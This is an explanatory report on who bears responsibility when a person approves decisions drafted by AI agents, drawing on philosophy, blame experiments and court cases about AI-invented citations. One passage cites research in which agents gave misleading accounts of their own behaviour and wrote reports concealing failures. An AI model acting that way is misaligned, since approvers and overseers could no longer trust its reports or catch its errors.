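# Who is accountable when a person approves decisions drafted by AI agents

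## How a person comes to approve what an AI drafted

An AI agent is a program, built around a large language model, that carries out a task in many steps. Unlike a simple chatbot, which only answers a question, an agent can search the web, open files, query a database and write a document before it returns to the person who set the task. Companies and public bodies now use agents to draft contracts, software changes, diagnoses, benefit decisions and court filings. In many of these settings the system is an advisory agent, which means it cannot put its draft into effect until a person, the approver, consents.

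Approving an AI's draft resembles the older practice of ministers signing what civil servants write, or senior lawyers signing what junior lawyers write. With an advisory agent, though, the approver may be the only person who handled the case, and so the only one who can be asked to explain it when it goes wrong. Whether the approver meaningfully decided anything depends a good deal on what they saw and how long they had to review it.

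### From goal to audit

Suppose a small-town museum asks a regional arts fund for $18,000 to digitise its old newspapers, and a grants officer there must approve the fund's answer. The decision has eight steps: setting the goal, gathering facts, narrowing the options, drafting, review, approval, execution and later audit. An advisory agent takes over gathering facts, narrowing the options and drafting.

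The fund's board sets the goal by deciding what the money is for and who may have it. People still do this step, at least in outline. Somebody then has to turn the board's policy into instructions the agent can apply. For example, "areas with little cultural provision" might be defined by distance to the nearest museum. The officer who signs may never have read that rule.

The agent then gathers the facts. It reads the application and the museum's accounts, looks up earlier grants and searches the web. A human caseworker learns things during this work that never get written down, for instance that two sets of figures disagreed until someone phoned the treasurer. When an agent does the work, the officer sees only the facts it kept, and doesn't know which sources it opened and set aside or which searches it never ran.

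Next, the agent narrows the options. The fund could pay in full, pay half, ask for a better budget, hold the application over to the next round or refuse. The agent compares these and recommends one. The officer can still pick an option that the draft leaves out, but has to think of it unprompted. It is easy to underrate how much of the choice this step settles.

Drafting a decision used to involve some checking too, because an officer who had to explain in full sentences why the museum qualified would sometimes discover that it didn't. An agent gives the officer finished reasons, which may not match the process behind the recommendation. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), a position paper on human oversight, cites research in which agents gave misleading accounts of their own behaviour or wrote reports that concealed failures. Even a simple question,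 such as why an agent changed its plan, can be impossible to answer in practice.

The officer reviews and approves the draft, and people tend to treat these as one step. Reviewing means comparing the draft with the file, while approving gives the draft force. An officer can approve in a second without reviewing, and a log that records only the click won't show the difference. Software can then send the letter and make the payment. Months later, an auditor may pull the file and ask why the museum got its money. If nobody stored the agent's searches and discarded options, the auditor can't see them either.

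Even before AI, approvers did not review everything behind a decision themselves. In *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, the federal judge Colleen McMahon (2026) described how proposals ordinarily move through the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), the US agency that funds scholarship in fields such as history and literature. A proposal goes through panels of peer reviewers, a staff recommendation and a council made up mostly of private citizens before it reaches the agency's chair. An NEH official testified that chairs accepted the council's recommendation more than 90% of the time because they trusted the peer review. Such a chair relies on other people's work about as heavily as any approver of AI drafts relies on the AI. But each earlier step involved people who had judged the proposal and whom the chair could question. An advisory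 agent combines several of these steps into one that has no such people in it.

### Who decides what in a coding session

Software development offers some of the best measurements of how people and agents divide decisions, because the work leaves a full transcript. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, from roughly 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. An AI model identified the meaningful decisions in each transcript, classified each one as planning or execution, and attributed it to the user or to Claude. Planning decisions cover what to do, which approach to take and what counts as done, while execution decisions cover which files to change, what code to write and which commands to run.

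On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. They stepped in fairly rarely, with about four turns in a typical session. Each instruction led the agent to take around ten actions, sometimes more than a hundred, and produce about 2,400 words of output. When Claude made over 80% of the planning decisions, each instruction led to about 16 actions.

This is consistent with people setting the goal and delegating most of the rest, though they also delegated part of the goal. Claude made close to a third of planning decisions, which include deciding what counts as done. When the agent decides that, the person reviews the work against a standard they did not choose. Experts, who are best able to check the work, also had more of it to check. Users whom the model rated as novices at the task got about five actions and 600 words per instruction, while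 experts got twelve actions and 3,200 words.

The 70/20 split counts every decision equally, so choosing an overall approach weighs no more than choosing a file. Anthropic was also studying its own product and relied on a model's reading of transcripts to measure the split. It left out non-interactive use, which makes up a substantial share of activity and where people presumably decide less. With code, a programmer can often run a test and find out within minutes whether the draft works. No such test exists for the museum's application, so the same division of labour would leave the grants officer with less evidence for judging the draft.

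### Approving a draft, approving a step, watching

"Approve" can describe arrangements that differ in what happens if the person does nothing. If the officer ignores a recommendation, the museum waits and no money is paid. The officer also sees the entire proposal at once and can judge it as a whole.

An agent may instead stop in the middle of a task and ask permission for its next action, such as running a command or sending an email. If the person does nothing, the agent stalls. The person sees only one step and has to supply the context themselves. According to Mitchell and colleagues, the approver must follow the agent's plan, remember its earlier actions, know its current state and foresee side effects. The approver is usually also the user, who has their own work to finish.

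Under the third arrangement, the agent acts unless someone stops it, so the person must notice any problem in time to intervene.

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) name five roles for the user, in order of rising autonomy for the agent: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An operator directs the work and must agree before the agent carries out any of its own suggestions. The paper uses "approver" more narrowly than in ordinary speech, for a user whom the agent contacts only when it is stuck, needs a password or needs sign-off on a consequential action. An observer can only read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for rating the risk of agents that organisations build for themselves, adopts the same five roles and calls for stricter governance as autonomy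 rises.

An approval can cover little of what an agent decides. In one example from Feng and colleagues, a user asks for a report on the economic impact of generative AI. At the approver level, the agent picks the datasets and runs the analysis on its own. It asks the user for login details, and later to confirm that the report should be a casual document in bullet points. The user has approved the format but had no say over which data to trust. Feng and colleagues stress that developers choose the level. The same model with the same tools can work at any of the five levels, so whoever configures the agent also decides which questions a person gets to answer.

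What a person has to approve seems to affect how often they refuse. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of requests for permission to take a single action, but rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval. The company suspects that many users approve single actions by reflex. It also grants that most of these requests were probably for safe, routine commands, and a plan contains more to disagree with. It is impossible to tell from the two rates alone how much each explanation matters. In August 2026 Anthropic began to replace the individual requests, by default on most of its subscription plans, with an automated check that blocks risky actions. This partly shifts the user's role from approving actions to monitoring them.

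### Accountability, moral responsibility and liability

When an approved decision turns out wrong, people ask who is responsible, and they may mean any of three things.

The political scientist Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament, an auditor or a superior. The actor must explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The consequences need only be possible, so an official who explains a decision well and goes unpunished has still been accountable. Openness alone is not enough. If a fund published all its agent's logs, nobody would be accountable until some forum examined them and put questions to someone. The actor is a person or an organisation, since a program can print an explanation on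 request but cannot lose a job or pay a fine.

Forums often struggle to find the right actor, which Bovens discusses as the problem of many hands. A British case illustrates this. The authorities in Birmingham barred supporters of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv from their team's match at Aston Villa on 6 November 2025. A police briefing that informed the ban contained eight errors, according to Manx Radio's *Ex West Midlands Police chief investigated over decision to ban Israeli fans*. One error was a match that never took place, apparently made up by Microsoft's Copilot assistant. A parliamentary committee criticised the use of unverified material, as Eichler (2026) reported in *MPs urge reform of local decision-making after fan ban review*. In August 2026 the police watchdog, the Independent Office for Police Conduct (2026), announced that it was investigating the conduct of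 the former chief constable, three officers and a staff member. It had not yet found any of them at fault.

Moral responsibility means deserving blame or credit for an outcome. Philosophers usually require that the person had some control over what happened and knew, or should have known, what they were doing. Liability is the legal duty to bear a penalty or pay for harm, and an organisation can be liable even though it has no mind to blame. Most Western legal systems accept corporate liability in some form, and as Bovens notes, this lets a court turn directly to the organisation without working out which official did what.

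In April 2025, more than 1,400 grants from the US National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), worth over $100 million, were cancelled within a few days. Two staff members of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting office in the US administration, drew up the list without reading the applications. One of them, Justin Fox, took grants that NEH staff had not linked to diversity programmes and pasted their short descriptions into ChatGPT. He asked whether each related "at all" to diversity, equity and inclusion, and asked for an answer in under 120 characters. ChatGPT answered yes for a history of how the plastics industry lobbied city governments.

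The answers went into a spreadsheet column headed "DEI Rationale". The NEH's acting chairman, Michael McDonald, received the spreadsheet without knowing that a chatbot had written the answers. He objected to some of the cancellations by email but conceded in the same message that "it's your decision". The DOGE staff overrode him and sent the termination letters with his name at the bottom. In May 2026 McMahon ruled that the terminations were unconstitutional and that DOGE had no authority to make them. The case, *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*, is now before a federal appeals court, according to the Constitutional Accountability Center, a legal advocacy group. Fox ran ChatGPT by hand, so it was not acting as an agent, but it drafted the reasons much as an advisory agent would.

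The government first gave the court 27 documents, none of which revealed the use of AI. After being ordered to complete the record, it produced about 3,700 more. Fox, his colleague and McDonald all had to answer questions under oath.

Moral responsibility looks narrower. McMahon found that the two DOGE staff members chose the grants and knew how the reasons had been produced. McDonald had formal authority (the right to decide) but not real authority (effective control over the outcome). He also did not know a fact that would have changed how he read the spreadsheet. If only he had been blamed, because his name was on the letters, he would have been what Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled. He still bears some responsibility, because he had seen reasons that he thought inadequate and let the letters go out under his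 name. How much this counts against him depends on what refusing would have achieved, and Fox had written to him the day before that "we'd prefer that you remain on our side".

The plaintiffs sued the agencies, and they sued the officials only in their official capacity, which in law amounts to suing the government. The acting chairman among the defendants was therefore Adam Wolfson, who held the post by then, although the letters carried McDonald's name. The government, rather than the people who chose the grants or lent their name, has to pay any money owed under the judgment.

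### The grants officer's day

The museum's application would be one of many on the grants officer's desk. The numbers below, which describe the officer's work, are invented.

| Quantity | Assumed value |
|---|---|
| Time the officer has for review | 360 minutes a day |
| Output of each agent | 20 drafted decisions a day |
| Drafts that contain a serious fault | 5% |
| Careful review | 12 minutes per draft, catches 80% of faults |
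| Quick review | under 4 minutes per draft, catches 40% of faults |

A serious fault is one that makes the decision wrong, such as a payment to an applicant who does not qualify or a refusal to one who does. Spelling mistakes do not count. Catching a fault means noticing it and stopping the draft. In a quick review, the officer reads little besides the draft. In a careful review, the officer also opens the file and checks the draft's facts against it, but still misses some faults.

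The fund can add agents whenever it likes, but the officer still has 360 minutes. The example also leaves out the sound drafts that real reviewers send back by mistake.

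## Why blame settles on the person who approves

Suppose the agent at the regional arts fund counts one donation twice in the museum's accounts, and so drafts an approval for a grant the museum does not qualify for. The grants officer signs and the fund pays out $18,000. The board wrote the policy behind this decision, a colleague turned it into rules for the agent, and a company's engineers trained the model. But when an auditor finds the mistake, the first questions will probably go to the officer.

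Philosophers writing about AI have mostly worried about the opposite problem, a "responsibility gap", in which nobody deserves the blame for a harm. But people who have suffered a loss seldom accept that nobody was responsible for it, so such a gap can lead them to blame the person who approved the decision, who is easy to find.

### The argument that nobody is responsible

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts from the usual view that responsibility requires knowledge and control, where control includes having real alternatives. With most machines, he argues, the operating manual determines who meets these conditions, because it describes what the machine will do and so gives the operator control. If you burn down your house while using a candle in the normal way, you are at fault, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.

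Learning machines upset this arrangement. Matthias imagines an office tower's lift system that adapts to passenger traffic and one day strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, causing them to miss an expensive meeting. The building's operator gave no command that caused the delay. The manufacturer could not have predicted it, because the system had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. A system that learns by trial and error has to make some errors, so the delay is not evidence of bad engineering. The manufacturer may know that 97% of its lifts run close to their best performance, but Matthias thinks this statistic does not help decide who is responsible for this delay.

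Matthias argues that responsibility requires control and foresight, and that nobody has enough of either over a learning machine, so nobody is responsible for some of what it does. Unlike the lifts he describes, most language models do not keep learning while they work. Their developers still can't predict what an agent will write, because that depends on what it reads during the task.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer robots*, reaches a similar conclusion about weapons that choose their own targets. In his example, an autonomous aircraft deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. The programmers may have warned the army that this could happen, and an autonomous system can by definition make choices they did not foresee. Blaming the programmers would be like blaming parents for what their grown children do. The commanding officer accepted some risk, as an officer does when firing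 artillery that may land off target, but did not choose this target. The machine cannot suffer, so nobody can punish it. Sparrow concludes that using such weapons would be wrong, because a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for each death.

Both philosophers considered putting a human approver in charge, and neither thought it would solve the problem. Matthias discusses a program that diagnoses lung cancer from microscope images. He writes in a footnote that an expert could verify each diagnosis and take responsibility for it, but that the program exists for places that have no expert, and anyone who had one would not need the program. Today, however, organisations routinely give advisory agents to experts who could do the work themselves, because reading a draft takes less time than writing one. Redoing the agent's work to verify it would remove most of that saving, so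 in practice approvers check less than the expert he described would have. Matthias also held that nobody can supervise a machine that has more information than its operator. An officer who sees only the facts the agent kept is in roughly that position.

Sparrow accepts that requiring human approval before a weapon fires would avoid his dilemma for a while, but he expects armies to drop the requirement as combat becomes too fast for people. He adds that even a person who makes the final decision may depend on decisions a machine has already made. His example is a fighter pilot whose display turns radar data into icons marked as friend or foe. If the icon is wrong and the pilot fires, it is unclear how far the pilot is responsible. The grants officer is in a similar position, but has more time and less at stake.

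### Objections to each step

One way to resist the argument is to deny that responsibility always requires control and foresight. Kiener's *AI and Responsibility* uses the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own. Most people would not blame the driver, but they would be appalled if he shrugged and said that the death had nothing to do with him. Kiener thinks this is because the driver owes the family an answer. In his view, a person is answerable for a harm if they caused it and had a duty to guard against it, even if they did everything that duty required. The driver's answer can simply be that he did his best and could not have prevented the death.

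Many people meet this test when an AI system causes harm. For a self-driving vehicle, Kiener considers the engineers, the testers, the officials who check compliance, the designers of the driver's display and the user. He concludes that many people are responsible, and that the practical difficulty is how to deal with so many. He admits that most philosophers do not count answerability without fault as a genuine form of moral responsibility. His argument also leaves Matthias partly right, because many people can owe an explanation even when nobody deserves blame. But it does give the grants officer a duty to explain the payment, even with a good excuse, because the officer signed off on it and had the job of preventing payments like it.

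Others reject the claim that nobody has enough control. In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke replies to Sparrow that a military chain of command already distributes responsibility among its members and can do the same for autonomous weapons. This approach suits organisations in which each level has defined duties. It would help less at the arts fund if nobody had the job of checking the rules given to the agent.

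In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Tigard (2021) denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. He treats responsibility as a flexible practice that people can extend to new kinds of technology. On a view like this, the fund can correct the agent and the way staff use it after the bad payment, without first finding a culprit. I think this is right about prevention, but it may not satisfy an applicant who lost a grant because the money went elsewhere.

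Others accept that there are gaps but doubt that they matter much. The philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller point out that bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions, and society tolerates this. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, reply that standards of care for bridges are settled, but people disagree about what counts as reasonable care with AI. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, goes further and welcomes some gaps, because he thinks it can be good to spare people the burden of tragic choices, in which every option wrongs someone. Few of the grants officer's decisions are like that, since most have a right answer in the file.

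Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also argue that "the" responsibility gap is really four problems, which need different remedies.

| Gap | What is missing | How it might look at the arts fund |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame | Everyone has a fair excuse for missing the double-counted donation |
| Moral accountability | Someone who can explain the decision to the people it affects | The officer cannot tell a rejected applicant why the agent ranked another one higher |
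| Public accountability | A public body that can explain itself to a forum | An auditor finds that a contractor wrote the rule that settled the case, and the contractor will not discuss it |
| Active responsibility | People who recognise their duty to prevent harm and act on it | The colleague who set up the agent assumes that catching errors is the officer's job |

Naming an approver helps most with the problem in the first row, because it gives people someone to blame, whether or not the approver deserves it. It helps little with the second and third unless the approver can find out why the agent made its recommendation. It may make the fourth worse, because everyone earlier in the process can assume that the approver will catch any mistake.

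### Many hands, one signature

Organisations struggled to assign responsibility long before AI. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson analysed the problem of many hands, in which so many officials contribute to a government decision that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the result. The Birmingham football ban is an example. Blaming whoever is at the top ignores how little that person may have known or controlled, while blaming everyone equally treats an official who objected like the one who pushed the decision through. Thompson wanted to judge each official by what that person did and knew.

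Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that AI makes this old problem worse. Their example is a car with an automated driving system. The carmaker, two software companies, a standards agency, a traffic authority, a licensing body and the other drivers whose data trained the system all influence what the car does. In public administration, discretion used to belong largely to caseworkers who met the citizens they dealt with. Automated systems move much of that discretion to programmers and data analysts, often at private firms, whose work the public rarely sees. A citizen harmed by a wrong record may then struggle to find out whom to ask, because different offices each contributed a small part of the error.

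When an advisory AI agent does some of the work that people would otherwise do, a body holding people to account for an individual decision has fewer people to question besides the approver.

### When responsibility does not add up

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, try to turn the gap into a theorem. They model a group of people and AI agents who influence one another, and lay down four conditions for dividing responsibility for an outcome among them:

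- Only members who affected the outcome get a share.
- No member's share exceeds the probability with which that member could foresee the outcome.
- At least one member gets a share that is more than trivial.
- The shares add up to one, so that no responsibility is left over.

One measure of an AI agent's autonomy, *A*, is the product of two fractions. The first is how often the agent acts in ways its supervisor would not approve. The second is the fraction of its beliefs that are independent of the supervisor's. An agent that scores 0.8 on both has an autonomy of 0.64.

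The theorem concerns feedback loops, in which a person responds to an AI agent and the agent adapts to the response. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that, under some assumptions about how agents choose their actions, no member of a loop can foresee certain outcomes with a probability above 1 − *A*, where *A* is the lowest autonomy of any AI agent in the loop. In a loop of *n* members, the shares of responsibility can therefore add up to no more than *n* × (1 − *A*). When *A* is greater than 1 − 1/*n*, that total is below one, so no division of responsibility meets all four conditions.

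In a loop of three, the autonomy threshold is two thirds. In one of the paper's invented examples, a trading system has an autonomy of 0.7. Each member can carry at most 0.3 of the responsibility, for a total of 0.9, so the remaining 0.1 belongs to nobody. More audits or oversight boards would not help, because they do not change what the members could foresee at the time. Tools that let the supervisor predict the agent better would help, but in this model they do so by lowering the agent's autonomy.

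The theorem does not apply to one-way review, however autonomous the agent is. A grants officer who reads a finished draft and approves or refuses it is outside any loop. If the officer sends the draft back with comments and the agent revises it, the two form a loop with a threshold of one half. With an autonomy of 0.64, each could carry at most 36% of the responsibility, leaving 28% assigned to neither. It seems odd that an arrangement should be less accountable when the officer engages with the draft than when the officer only clicks approve. The model shows who influences whom, but it shows little about how much an officer learns by asking questions.

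I also have doubts about two of the conditions. If the shares must add up to one, a larger share for one person means less for the others, but two people who push a stranger's car off a cliff can each be fully to blame. The cap on foresight also assigns too little blame to people who take risks. An officer who knows that one draft in twenty has a serious fault, and signs without reading, can deserve full blame for a bad payment that was only 5% likely.

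Under the model, software can bear much of the responsibility even below the threshold. If the agent's autonomy were 0.4, the officer could carry at most 0.6 of the responsibility, leaving at least 0.4 to the agent. Tibebu and Shemtaga ran their model on 3,000 randomly generated groups and found the threshold where they expected it. They acknowledge that this shows the model is consistent, and that they have not yet measured autonomy in any real organisation.

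The paper is more useful on what happens when an organisation names a responsible person. An organisation whose agents are above the threshold can still give one person a substantial share of responsibility and allocate all of the rest. If that person had no effect on the outcome, this breaks the conditions on influence and foresight. An approver with a working veto did affect the outcome, so the likely problem is foresight. The approver's share may be larger than what they could have foreseen, even though the organisation has a complete chart of who is responsible for what.

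### Accepting responsibility in advance

In reply to Sparrow, Champagne and Tonkens (2013) suggest in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, roughly, that a person could make up for missing control by agreeing to take the blame. A senior officer or politician could publicly accept responsibility for whatever a military's autonomous robots do, including things that nobody predicted. They call this "blank check" responsibility. The person need have no causal link to a particular killing apart from the earlier promise, and gets the prestige of high office in exchange.

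Champagne and Tonkens admit that assigning responsibility without a causal link resembles scapegoating, but they consider it fair if the person understood the terms and agreed to them. By that test, the arrangement is not very fair to most approvers. The grants officer does not have high standing and gets no special reward for taking on the risk. Approving the agent's drafts may have been added to the job, and refusing might have meant looking for another one. The officer may also not know how often the agent makes mistakes, which makes it hard to consent to answering for them.

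With an advance promise, an injured person still knows whom to approach, and the person who made the promise has a reason to ask hard questions before the system goes into use. The second benefit depends on the promise coming from someone who can delay or cancel the system, such as the fund's director. A grants officer who can reject a draft usually has no power to stop the fund from using the agent.

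### The moral crumple zone

Blame can also fall on the nearest person even when no promise was made. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) takes its term from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and of the people who designed and managed it.

Her first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level in the reactor, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, a *Los Angeles Times* headline blamed the accident mainly on human error. The presidential commission criticised the plant's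 management and the design of its controls, but also wrote that the equipment was good enough to have kept the accident minor "except for human failures". Managers had known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started the accident, but had kept the reactor running.

The second case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots in control. One of them raised the nose when he should have lowered it, and the aircraft crashed within about four and a half minutes. Airbus knew these sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, but not yet on this aircraft. American news reports focused on the pilots.

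Elish connects this to how regulators certify autopilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a set amount of time to take over. But long periods of monitoring make pilots less alert and less practised, so they are likely to do badly in a sudden handover. Certification does not cover failures in the handover itself, so when one happens, the autopilot still counts as having worked and the blame falls on the pilot.

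Elish also describes a case in which the operators escaped blame. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a computerised radiation machine, gave several patients massive overdoses. The machine showed the technicians an error message that suggested no dose had been delivered, so some of them tried again. Press coverage blamed the computer. Elish thinks two things protected the technicians. They had no way of seeing that anything was wrong, and the accidents became public only after months of investigation had pointed to the manufacturer. Blame seems more likely to settle on an operator when the accident is sudden and public, and when the operator visibly did something that might have gone differently. Approving a decision is almost by definition a visible act of that kind, because it leaves a record that someone said yes.

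Elish chose her cases to explain the idea, so they don't show how often blame is misplaced. Her evidence is mostly press coverage and official reports. Calling blame misplaced also requires a view of how much the operator deserved, and she offers no way to measure that. The Air France pilots, for example, had enough information to recover, at least in theory. Two later stories test where the idea applies.

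### Tempe and the invented books

On 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. Within days, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver could face charges. Elish notes that investigators soon found the software had failed to recognise Herzberg as a pedestrian. Uber's system also disabled the car's factory-fitted automatic braking whenever the car was driving itself.

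Elish wrote before the case reached court. In 2019 a prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. Later that year the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, said the probable cause of the crash was that the driver was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its drivers among the contributing factors. Uber had earlier cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

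Vasquez deserved some of the blame. Watching the road was her whole job, she could have braked, and she was looking away. Her case still fits Elish's idea because the blame fell so unevenly. Uber decided to have one person watch an automated car for hours, although researchers had known for decades that people do this badly, and it removed a safeguard that might have stopped the car. Uber settled with Herzberg's family, but only Vasquez was convicted of a crime. Uber's managers had plenty of control and foresight, if those are what matter for blame. Although they could not have predicted this particular crash, they could have foreseen that some of their drivers would stop paying attention.

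In the second story, which involved no injuries, the *Chicago Sun-Times* carried a summer supplement on 18 May 2025 that recommended 15 books, ten of which did not exist. The list credited the invented titles to real novelists, including Isabel Allende and Andy Weir. A freelance writer for King Features, which sells ready-made content to newspapers, had produced the list with the help of an AI chatbot. He told reporters that he had not checked it and that the fault was entirely his. King Features stopped working with him.

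He was not in a moral crumple zone as Elish defines it, because he had almost complete control. He chose to use the chatbot, knew that it could make things up, and could have found the errors in a few minutes with a library catalogue. He took all the blame, but others deserved some of it. King Features sold the supplement without noticing that two-thirds of the titles on its list were made up, and the *Sun-Times* printed it without its newsroom reviewing it. The newspaper's journalists, who had no part in the supplement, publicly objected to its appearing alongside their work. Each organisation seems to have assumed that somebody else had checked the supplement.

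### How people assign blame in experiments

Cases like these reach the news because they are unusual, so experiments are a better guide to how people generally assign blame. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Awad, Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues asked participants about imagined accidents in which a car killed a pedestrian. Each car had a main driver and a second driver who could step in. The researchers varied whether each was a person or a machine, and which of them made a mistake.

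When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether human or machine, but when both made mistakes, they blamed the machine less than the person. An approver who misses an agent's error is in roughly the second situation, because the agent erred in the draft and the approver in the review. The researchers warned that if juries set the standards for automated cars, they might go too easy on faulty technology.

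Bernstein, Sheppard, Bruno and colleagues tested a case closer to professional review in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025). They had more than 1,300 US adults read about a lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer. Some participants read that the radiologist had used no AI, some that an AI had also missed the problem, and others that the AI had found it but the radiologist had disagreed. The figures below give the share who sided with the patient.

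| What the AI did | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56% | 65% |
| AI also missed it | 50% | 64% |
| AI found it and the radiologist disagreed | 73% | 79% |

People had much less sympathy for the radiologist who overruled an AI that turned out to be right. Agreeing with an AI that was wrong gave the radiologist almost no protection, which is the most important result for approvers. People judged the radiologist who agreed with the AI's error about as harshly as one who had worked alone, and the differences from the first row are small enough to be chance.

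When participants also learned how often the AI raised false alarms, the share siding with the patient after a disagreement fell from 73% to 49% for the brain bleed, but only from 79% to 73% for the cancer. A radiologist who knew of these results might start agreeing with every alarm, including the false ones, because a recorded disagreement looks so bad afterwards.

Both experiments used imagined cases, and the participants did not deliberate as a jury would. Neither experiment included someone who signs dozens of an agent's drafts in a day. A radiologist looks at the scan directly, while the grants officer may see only what the agent wrote about the file. People might therefore be more lenient towards the officer, or they might think the officer should have opened the file.

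### The case for blaming the approver

There are good reasons to hold approvers responsible, and the most practical is that blame encourages care. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that people who can always escape blame have less reason to pay attention and keep up their skills. This argument assumes that more care would prevent the harm, and at the arts fund it would prevent some of it. In every 100 drafts, careful review catches four of the five serious faults and quick review catches two. Fear of blame might therefore stop two more bad decisions per 100 drafts, if it turned quick reviews into careful ones and the officer had time for them. One fault would still get through, and blaming the officer for it would mean punishing them for bad luck.

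Reprimanding only the officer who signed for every bad payment also gives the people who could reduce the 5% fault rate little incentive to do so. That rate depends on the agent, the instructions someone gave it and the quality of the applications.

Concentrating responsibility also gives victims someone to question. Sparrow thinks that the relatives of people killed in war are entitled to know who was responsible and what that person's reasons were. A rejected applicant has a weaker but similar claim. A named approver can spare the applicant the cruelty of being sent back and forth between the fund and the software company. For this to work, the approver needs to know why the decision went as it did, which is a matter of information more than control. An officer who can only say that the draft looked fine gives the applicant someone to be angry with, but no explanation. The acting chairman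 in the humanities grants case was little better able to explain the cancellations.

The last reason is that the approver could have refused. I find this the most persuasive of the three, because without the signature the money would have stayed in the fund's account. The argument requires that a refusal would have held, which was not true for the acting chairman. It also requires that the officer had some reason to refuse. An officer with a veto can stop a draft from taking effect, but has no reason to do so if the fault isn't visible in the draft. The report later covers what gives an approver real control, the penalties that courts impose on people who sign, and the liability of their employers.

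An officer who never opened the file has a weak excuse if they say they could not have known about the double-counted donation. They chose to sign without looking, knowing that drafts are sometimes wrong, and a person can deserve blame for ignorance they could easily have avoided. The excuse is much stronger if the officer had no time to look.

Suppose the fund's director sets a daily target that leaves time only for quick reviews. The director cannot know which payments will be wrong, but can expect about three serious faults to get through in every hundred drafts. Matthias thought such statistical knowledge could not settle who was responsible for a particular error. But it is relevant to the director's responsibility, because the director chose that number of errors when setting the target. The officer should still have to explain the museum's grant, but the director should also have to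 explain why nobody had time to read the file.

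## What courts, statutes and professional rules ask of the person who signs

The grants officer and the fund's director may both deserve some blame for a bad payment, but legal rules seldom divide responsibility in proportion to blame. Some put the whole duty on whoever signs. Others require evidence beyond the signature that somebody reviewed the decision, or hold the organisation liable for what its staff did. Which rule applies matters to an employer deciding how many minutes an approver gets for each draft.

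### Lawyers who sign for invented cases

Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer must sign every filing in a civil case. By signing, the lawyer certifies that, after a reasonable inquiry, they believe the legal arguments have support in existing law or make a serious case for changing it. The rule long predates AI chatbots and applies however the lawyer produced the draft.

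*Mata v. Avianca* (2023) was the first prominent case in which a court sanctioned lawyers for citing decisions invented by a chatbot. Steven Schwartz, a New York lawyer, had used ChatGPT for research in a passenger's injury claim against an airline. Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that federal court, so a colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the filing without reading any of the cases. Judge P. Kevin Castel wrote that lawyers may use a reliable AI tool but must ensure that their filings are accurate. In June he fined both lawyers and their firm $5,000 jointly. He found bad faith, partly because they had stood by the cases after the airline's lawyers and the court questioned them.

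LoDuca's position was similar to the grants officer's, because he signed a draft he had not prepared and trusted the person who gave it to him. The firm was also held accountable for its role. Its legal database gave Schwartz only limited access to federal cases, which made it harder for him to check what ChatGPT had told him.

Damien Charlotin's public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, lists court decisions about filings that relied on material invented by AI. It held an estimated 712 decisions at the end of 2025, about 90% of them written that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). The legal software vendor Vaquill reported that the number had tripled to 2,184 by 10 October 2026, with 1,492 from the United States. The database includes cases of people who represented themselves, and covers only cases in which a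 court noticed the problem. Nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI over the same period, so the rise doesn't show that lawyers have become more careless.

Penalties have grown too. In March 2026 a federal court in Oregon sanctioned one lawyer more than $100,000, according to heise online's *AI hallucinations in court* (2026). A New York federal judge imposed sanctions that ended the case, then ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the opposing lawyers who had uncovered the false citations, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. Ending a case also hurts the client, who usually cannot check a citation.

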